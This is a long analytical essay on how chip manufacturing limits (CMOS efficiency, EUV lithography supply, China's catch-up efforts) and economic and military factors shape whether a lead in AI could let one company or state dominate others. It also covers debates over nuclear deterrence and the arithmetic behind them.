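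Extra transistors are useful only if the chip's owner can power and cool them. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much more energy-efficient chips could become with CMOS, the transistor technology that nearly all processors use. They looked at the energy a chip uses to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy it loses through leakage.

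For switching, they started from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor operating at this limit would make constant errors, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times as much energy. Ho and colleagues assumed that a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each operation on 4-bit numbers, a low precision that is good enough for some AI work.

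Wires are a bigger problem. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with its length, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. The energy per centimetre at a given voltage has barely fallen in 10 to 20 years, because thinner wires carry signals more slowly and the best insulating materials tend to be brittle. Overall, Ho and colleagues estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude, so the true improvement could be as low as a few dozen times or as high as a couple of thousand.

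The energy efficiency of chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips will have become about twice as efficient since 2023, and the remaining hundredfold improvement possible with CMOS would take another 18 years. AI that made chip research ten times as fast could achieve it in about two years. After that, the leader's CMOS chips would stop improving, while its rivals' could still catch up.

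The leader might escape this ceiling with a new kind of chip. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a chip at Landauer's limit could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, assuming a typical operation has to erase about ten bits. That is roughly three million times their figure for chips at the time. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory do even better. They call the paper a rough research note. Nobody has a practical design for such a chip, but if only the leader found one, its advantage could be a factor of thousands or more until someone copied it, and most of the arithmetic below would matter much less.

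### How large one chip can be

A lithography machine prints one rectangle of the wafer at a time, measuring at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Engineers call this the reticle limit. Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, is already close to it. High NA optics, which print the finest features, cut the rectangle in half, so a leader using them would have to make smaller chips or print each large one in two halves that line up almost perfectly.

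Defects make large chips expensive even below the limit. If defects land at random, then

share of chips without a defect = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 90 percent of one-square-centimetre phone chips have no defects, compared with 45 percent of eight-square-centimetre AI chips. With five times as many defects, those shares fall to 61 percent and 2 percent. Designers reduce the losses by including spare circuits. Nvidia sells H100s with 132 of their 144 processing blocks switched on, so a chip with a few defective blocks can still be sold.

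Designers can also get round the reticle limit itself. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large chips in one package so that they work as one. Cerebras, another American chip designer, leaves nearly the whole wafer in one piece and sells it as a single chip more than 50 times the size of an H100, with spare cores to replace those that have defects. The benefit is that data doesn't have to travel between chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, and sending it to another chip takes between 1 and 10. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.)

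A leader could gain efficiency from better packaging or whole-wafer chips, but neither would give it more silicon, since the same wafer can be made into either one Cerebras chip or about 60 chips the size of an H100.

### How many chips the world can make

ASML (2026) said in July 2026 that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines that year. It planned to raise both numbers by 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring EUV capacity to about 110 machines a year. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that by October the company expected this capacity to fall short of demand in both years and was considering a larger increase for 2028. Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

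Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 podcast interview how these machines limit the supply of AI chips. He measured the chips by the electricity that a data centre full of them can draw.

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
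3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Making a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about three and a half EUV machines.

Seventy-five wafers an hour is well below the 195 in ASML's specifications. If fabs could get closer to 195, each machine would support more chips.

Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March and would have about 700 by 2030. If all of them made AI chips, which they won't, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts a year. In July, ASML described a more ambitious expansion. If it carries this out and then stays at 110 machines a year, chipmakers would have about 750 machines by 2030, enough for 215 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by then, which is about a quarter of that.

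The supply chain for EUV machines is a bigger obstacle than money. Patel estimates that three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt data centre they make possible costs about $50 billion. But each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, and the optics and wafer stage from Europe. Many of these suppliers have lived through earlier booms and busts, and Patel thinks they don't believe the forecasts for AI enough to add much capacity.

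The machines also need a fab to house them, which takes two to three years to build. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC was short of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor where the machines go, and would be unable to meet demand for the next two years. They expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Diverting wafers from phones has been a quick way to get more AI chips, but there will soon be few left to divert.

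Memory is also in short supply. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes up about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and newer versions will need closer to four times as much. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent fall in phone and computer sales would free only about 3 percent of the world's memory. Packaging was the main shortage a few years ago, but it has eased, partly because Amkor, ASE and Intel can do some of the work that TSMC used to do.

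Google has already run into these limits. Its TPU was a proven design, and Google could afford more of them. But when it asked TSMC for a big increase in 2025, Patel says, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026. Nvidia had booked its wafers much earlier, in some cases with orders it could not cancel. Patel pieced this account together from supply data and warns that it is his own interpretation. A developer whose AI invented an excellent chip next month would also have to wait for manufacturing capacity.

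### What share of the world's compute could the leader get?

Suppose the leader gets a share s of the world's advanced wafers, and each of its wafers provides m times as much compute as anyone else's. Then

leader's share of new compute = sm ÷ (sm + 1 − s)

If the leader has 5 percent of the wafers and its chips are four times as good as everyone else's, it gets about 17 percent of new compute. The table gives its share for other values.

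| Share of wafers | Chips 2 times as good | 4 times | 19 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 95% | 99% |

A leader with 5 percent of the wafers needs chips 19 times as good to get half of new compute. If its chips are only four times as good, it needs 20 percent of the wafers. Half of new compute might not be enough to dictate terms. To have ten times as much new compute as everyone else combined, a leader with chips four times as good would need 71 percent of the wafers.

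At the recent pace of improvement in energy efficiency, a fourfold advantage equals about five and a half years of progress, and a 19-fold advantage about eleven and a half. AI might open a gap that large, and the estimated hundredfold headroom is enough to allow it. Compute per joule stands in here for compute per wafer. Where electricity is scarcer than wafers, s can be the leader's share of the electricity instead.

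Keeping the gap would be harder, because m is the ratio of the leader's chip efficiency to its rivals' in the same year. Suppose the leader reaches the CMOS limit, with chips 100 times as efficient as today's. When its rivals reach 25 times today's efficiency, m is 4, and when they reach 50 times, m is 2. The leader would then need a third of the world's wafers to keep half of new compute.

At some point, then, the leader would have to make chips in much larger volume. To go from 5 percent of today's EUV machines, or about 14, to 20 percent of a hypothetical 750 machines in 2030, or 150, it would have to acquire about 136 more. Since ASML expects customers to want more machines than it can make in 2027 and 2028, the leader might get few before 2029. If it got none until then, and ASML made 110 machines a year in 2029 and 2030, the leader would have to buy more than 60 percent of them or take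 over companies that already have machines. Every other chipmaker would know about the expansion years before the fabs opened.

Chips already in data centres delay the change further. Suppose they amount to two years of ordinary output, and the leader owns 5 percent of them. If it now gets 5 percent of new wafers and its chips are four times as good, it will have under 10 percent of all compute after one year and about 13 percent after three. If its chips are 19 times as good, it will have 27 percent after one year and 38 percent after three. The two-year figure is invented, and fast growth would make old chips matter less. For example, when output doubles every year, all earlier chips add up to only one year of current output.

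### China's attempt to catch up

China has been spending heavily to overcome these limits, but export controls have kept EUV machines out since 2019. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, prints its best chips with immersion DUV machines. These can't print features as fine as EUV machines can in a single exposure, so SMIC prints the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra exposure takes time on a scarce machine and adds a chance of misalignment.

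China has got further without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography than many people expected. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, attributed China's 7-nanometre chips to machines stockpiled from ASML and dismissed rumours of 5-nanometre chips. But TechInsights analysts took apart the Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and found that SMIC had made it on a more advanced process called N+3. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, describes China as approaching the 5-nanometre class, but with bigger chips, lower yields and longer manufacturing times. Experts told him that going much further was unlikely to make economic sense.

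TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) doubts that N+3 will be viable for data centres, because AI chips are much larger than phone chips and yields would be low. The yield formula above shows how a process that is good enough for phone chips can produce almost no working AI chips. Still, a government that badly wanted AI chips might be willing to throw most of them away, or make small ones and join them together, using far more wafers for the same compute. If everyone else got four times as much compute from each wafer, China would need about 31 percent of the world's wafers to get 10 percent of new compute.

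China would also need more lithography machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. Both numbers cover only immersion DUV machines (ChinaTechNews, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026), so they leave out ASML's EUV machines. China plans to make about 20 immersion DUV machines in 2027, when ASML expects to make about 170. The Chinese machines also take longer to qualify for production because they are less reliable than ASML's, and some critical parts still come from Japan.

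These first machines arrived soon after a much more cautious forecast. In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* matched China's prototypes to ASML's old machines and assumed that China would progress at the pace ASML had. China's best DUV prototype of 2025 resembled an ASML machine from 2007, and the industry took another 8 to 11 years to go from there to making 7-nanometre chips, so the forecast put China's equivalent between 2033 and 2036. The same method gave 2037 to 2039 for EUV. News of mass production came out in July 2026, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 percent in a day.

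Five machines make the forecast's dates look rather late, but they don't refute it, because it was about making 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale with domestic machines. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years. UBS agrees that EUV will take much longer and thinks China is unlikely to manage it within a decade. China finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but by August 2026 there were no reports of it making a working chip.

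The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China might develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. China knows from the start that tin works as a source of EUV light, whereas ASML first spent time on xenon. China has also recruited former ASML engineers and bought second-hand parts, and about 100 recent graduates are taking components apart to learn how to copy them. AI can help with software and simulation, though the size of that effect is one of the forecast's largest uncertainties.

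China's chipmakers also depend on foreign suppliers for light-sensitive coatings, since domestic companies make less than 1 percent of what they use even for DUV. They have been reluctant to use Chinese lithography machines when they could get ASML's, which makes it hard for Chinese toolmakers to fix problems that show up only in a working fab. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported a claim made that November by SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, that its new chipmaking machines get over 90 percent of their key components from Chinese suppliers and are moving into volume production. The limited use of Chinese machines in fabs is a reason for caution about this claim. SMEE's earlier machines sold mostly for packaging, which is much less demanding than making chips, so large orders from SMIC would be better evidence.

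An American AI developer that tried to replace ASML would have much better AI than China has had so far, but it would still need coatings, mirrors and a fab willing to test flawed machines until they worked well.

### Do the limits favour the leader or its rivals?

Physical limits help rivals somewhat, because they cap what the leader can gain from any one discovery and give everyone else a fixed target to catch up with. Fabs are also slow to build, which gives rivals time to respond.

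But scarcity favors companies that already have the machines. In *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, Lapedus quotes an analyst who expected TSMC to get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV machines in 2027 and to want about 45. A newcomer would have to compete with a customer that can't get enough machines itself. Improvements to existing machines also go to their owners. If better software or a brighter light source let the present EUV machines process 20 percent more wafers, that would be like adding about 55 machines, nearly a year of ASML's output, and most of the benefit would go to TSMC and a few others.

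The scarcity of chipmaking capacity currently favours the United States and its allies as a group over China. It helps a single AI developer much less, because the developer owns no EUV machines and has to buy its chips from companies that do. A developer could change this with exclusive contracts, or a government could by deciding who gets the wafers.

Software gives the leader another way to get ahead. Davidson and colleagues compared how far each part of AI's supply of computation could grow before it reached physical limits:

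| Source of growth | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10 trillion-fold |
| Better chips of the current kind | About 200-fold |
| Better chips of any kind, near Landauer's limit | About a million-fold |
| More chips, using solar energy that reaches Earth | About 300,000-fold |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | A further billion-fold |

The software estimate is the most speculative. It starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI would use about 100,000 times as many to train GPT-6, then still in the future, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100,000. They guessed that better data and better algorithms could make training more efficient than the brain by a factor of between ten thousand and a trillion, and took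 the middle of the range. The estimate for more chips is based only on energy, not on how soon anyone could build them. If chip output grew by 30 percent a year, as ASML's planned capacity does, a 300,000-fold increase would take 48 years.

In the share formula, better software has the same effect as better chips. Suppose the leader has 5 percent of new wafers, chips four times as good, and software that does five times as much with each operation. Its combined advantage is 20-fold, which gives it just over half of the world's new effective compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fivefold software advantage is a lead of only about 18 months. Such a lead would be much easier to get than the additional 15 percent of the world's wafers that the leader would need to reach half without it.

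In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) similarly expect that an explosion based on software alone would concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also needs more chips and factories would spread it over many countries and industries. This seems right for the early stages. But a rival can steal better software or develop it independently and then use it at once on every chip it owns, and it can't copy 150 EUV machines that way. A leader with better software would therefore want to use it to get more chips before the software leaked, and for that it would again have to wait in the queue at ASML and TSMC.

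### What would a deliberate cap on chip output add?

Besides the limits set by physics and industry, governments could impose their own. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an early essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, discusses how they might do this. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern was mainly interested in brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer and would probably need enormous computing power. If emulation is dangerous, governments might want to delay it by slowing progress in chips.

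Gwern's argument depends on how few places make chips. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's production, and a new fab already cost billions of dollars. Terrorists pose little threat to fabs because they are so well built, but a state could easily regulate them or shut them down. One objection is that regulation would drive the industry into many small, hidden fabs. Gwern replies that chipmaking is centralised because large fabs make each chip much more cheaply, so scattering production would itself make chips expensive and slow progress.

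According to Gwern, if chip research stopped, fabs would go on making today's chips with small improvements. If the fabs stopped, knowing how to make chips would be of little use, because anyone could make only small, very expensive batches. The essay doesn't argue that governments should stop either one. More expensive computing would slow economic growth and hurt poor countries most, and Gwern says he can't make the case that this would be worth it.

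A ban on new EUV machines would be fairly easy to check today, since one company makes them all and ships only about 65 a year. But it would leave the existing machines running, and by Patel's figures these could make 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. A cap meant to have an effect soon would have to limit what fabs produce. It would also have to count compute instead of wafers, because a leader with chips four times as good would get four times as much compute from each wafer in its quota.

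A cap on total chip output would keep the leader from pulling ahead by expanding production, since it could get more wafers only by taking them from someone else. Rivals would have less reason to fear that it would suddenly build far more fabs than they could. But software would keep improving, though more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, so a cap on chips alone could leave a software leader even further ahead.

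Starting shares would matter a great deal under a cap. When output grows quickly, new chips soon outnumber old ones, and a country that is behind has a chance to catch up. With a cap, the old chips would make up much more of the total for as long as they lasted. If governments divided production in proportion to what each country makes now, China would be agreeing to stay behind, so it would probably ask for a larger quota than its fabs can fill.

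## Would a lead in AI and chips be enough to dominate other states?

The risk a country takes by accepting a smaller share of the world's chips depends on what the leader can do with its larger share. Some people expect even a small lead in AI to be enough for domination, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, whoever is ahead will improve fastest, so a small gap will keep growing. They think the leader could then use its AI to develop weapons that would disable a rival's defences cheaply and at little risk. But a leader could pull far ahead in AI and still be unable to do this, especially to a rival with nuclear weapons.

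### How long would the lead have to be?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive even if AI transformed the world gradually. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and with many projects making progress at once. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over such a world.

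He started with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is only 0.3 to 3 years, and an AI company might well have a lead of that size.

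Kokotajlo thought one project could extend its lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, which it is unlikely to do. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to build on and pulls further ahead of the runner-up. Spies and leaks would narrow the gap, but he expected them to be only a little more effective than they are now, because people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought one company would leak much less than a whole economy like Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

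In his scenario, the leading company starts a year ahead and its lead later narrows to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival will find those 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

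He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one of which entered three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with the projects if each keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

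Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely AI progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought a company could probably gain one if it did about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought domination was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

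A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. This seems right for weapons that already exist. A tank with a better gunsight wins the battle even if the other side will have the same gunsight next year, but the leader has to fight before then.

A lead in chips is less vulnerable to this problem, because a rival can't copy fabs and EUV machines as quickly as it can copy ideas.

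### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considered a more peaceful route to domination, in which one country's economy might grow to dwarf all the others without the country attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one's share of their combined output never changes. Davidson expects growth to keep speeding up once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.) To illustrate this, he used the equation

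output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output. Its growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 3 and 2, and k is 0.01. At first the larger grows by 3 percent a year and the smaller by 2 percent.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
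|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 98% |

Four months after year 33, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so growth would have to slow before then. But the smaller country would already be far behind.

When countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. He thinks the United States might reach it alone, since Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States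 would produce 200 units for every 75 produced elsewhere, or about 73 percent of world output.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader might accept this if its economy were doubling every few weeks, or it might use the possibility of a break to negotiate better terms.

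Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that would make the United States richer. Davidson thinks a bloc of democracies might do this to authoritarian countries, as democracies already do to some extent with chips, or a small group might do it after seizing power in a coup.

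Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country wouldn't face this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

He also considered expansion into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an enormous economy. But if a country with 60 percent of world output could claim only 60 percent of the energy, its share would stay the same. Expanding into space would help more with keeping a lead. If a country had 90 percent of world output because of better technology, others would catch up once it reached the limits of what technology can do, unless it had claimed 90 percent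 of the solar system by then.

A single company would find this much harder. Davidson imagined one that had a monopoly on the best AI, owned $1 trillion of factories and robots, and had nine months before competitors caught up. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double its own capital every month. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matched people, and he thought the company would probably not succeed. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already been through a software explosion.

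### A simulation of runaway leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled this dispute mathematically for RAND, an American policy research organisation. He defined a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He stressed that such an advantage doesn't necessarily let the leader coerce anyone.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The follower can narrow each gap by copying and investing. But better AI encourages wider use, wider use helps developers improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. When hardware limits how much AI each side can use and investment responds quickly, the leader can pull away if

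β × μ > λₓ × (λₕ + μ)

Here β measures how much AI improves from wider use, and μ measures how strongly extra income increases hardware. λₓ and λₕ are the rates at which the technology and hardware gaps would change without these effects, and are negative if the gaps would close.

Suppose both gaps would close by about a fifth a year, so λₓ and λₕ are both −0.2. Sytsma let μ range from 0.003, roughly today's level of investment in AI infrastructure, to 0.1, a wartime effort. At 0.1, the right side of the formula is 0.02, so the leader pulls away if β is above 0.2. At 0.003, the right side is about 0.04, while the left side can't exceed 0.003 because β is at most 1, so the follower catches up. A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader down and still protect its lead, if the leader puts enough of its income into making more chips.

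Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months and counted how often its income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, investment adjusts fast | 100-fold gap, investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
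| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The leader and follower were heading back towards balance in only 20 to 24 percent of runs, and a longer head start barely changed this share. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but hadn't reached 100-fold, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

These figures shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so the technology gap was bound to reinforce itself in about five eighths of runs. Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps, and nearly all the others came from reinvestment in hardware. The upper limit of 0.5 depends partly on his assumption that a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research would stay with the leader instead of spreading. Davidson was most uncertain about how much would spread, and the simulation can't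 resolve that.

The model is more useful for comparing different kinds of lead. Sytsma tested what the follower could do after the leader became five times as rich. The strongest restrictions the model allowed on the leader's technology, hardware and use of AI prevented 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps that didn't involve self-improving AI, but only 12 percent of those that did. Even with self-improving AI, the gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold. Sytsma also assumed that AI could replace human workers completely and would stay under control. He left out alliances and war, which a follower would have plenty of time to consider during ten years of steadily falling behind.

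### Would better weapons be enough?

A country might use its AI to win militarily long before its economy dwarfed everyone else's. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition did not outnumber the Iraqis, but it destroyed their army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

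He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's, but a one-year lead would equal only ten years of normal progress. He also thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI improves very quickly, perhaps because the leader could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them.

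The Gulf War shows how one-sided a battle can be when one army has much better equipment. It is weaker evidence that such an advantage lets one state dominate another, because the coalition fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could otherwise defeat its rivals but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly would have overcome those weapons too, leaving its rivals powerless against it. The Gulf War is an example of subnuclear dominance, but a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia would require a strategic monopoly.

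### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. If robots were building its factories, the leader could also make thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival had.

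Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, were more sceptical in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They discussed how AI might help an attacker against each part of a nuclear deterrent and how the defender could respond.

| Target | How AI might help the attacker | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combines faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites | Seawater blocks radar, and decoys can play recordings of submarines |
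| Missiles on trucks | Searches huge numbers of satellite images | Crews use tunnels, netting and dummy trucks, and move at night or under cloud |
| Missiles in flight | Tells warheads from decoys and helps design cheaper interceptors | The defence has under 30 minutes, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors |
| Command systems | Finds ways to hack networks and delay orders | States have backup networks, very deep bunkers and some equipment that may not be digital |

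Destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to launch if Britain is destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

The attacker also has to destroy every target at once, without a rehearsal. Suppose there are 100 submarines, trucks and silos, and it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent each, this rises to 90 percent, but a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In reality the outcomes would be correlated, since a new sensor might reveal every submarine, or a decoy might fool every sensor.

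*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for how much a state must stand to gain before a first strike is worth the risk:

gain needed = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose I is 1 and D is 1,000. At a 99 percent chance of success, the gain must be about 11 to justify attacking. At 37 percent, it must be about 1,700, more than the damage from retaliation. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation doesn't restrain a race for AI in this way, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser couldn't strike back. But the loser would still have nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about whether the winner could disable them.

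Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case for the attacker. He argues that deterrence has held more because defeating it is expensive than because it is physically impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a submerged submarine, and satellite lasers can probe up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one. Pimpale thinks AI could make these systems affordable by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from intellectual work.

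His figures don't quite support a reversal. He illustrates the present balance with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, and the reversal with a $100,000 interceptor. That would require a hundredfold reduction in the interceptor's cost, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two equally expensive. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious. Research and administration made up roughly half to two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examined. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Still, a country with a much larger economy might be willing to pay for interceptors even at equal cost.

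The defender would also see much of this coming, since nobody can secretly launch tens of thousands of interceptors. It could quickly and cheaply hide more trucks under netting, but more thorough changes would take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which the builders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. Winter-Levy added that other states might not notice if the attacker's AI suddenly got better at analysing data it was already collecting, which would give them less time to respond. He and Lalwani accepted that very fast AI progress could create a dangerous period before the defender adapted.

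If a few weapons survived, the leading state would have to decide how much damage it could accept. Many academics hold that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, so destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal would achieve little. US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could strengthen the leading state's position even without a perfect first strike, by making its threats to escalate more believable.

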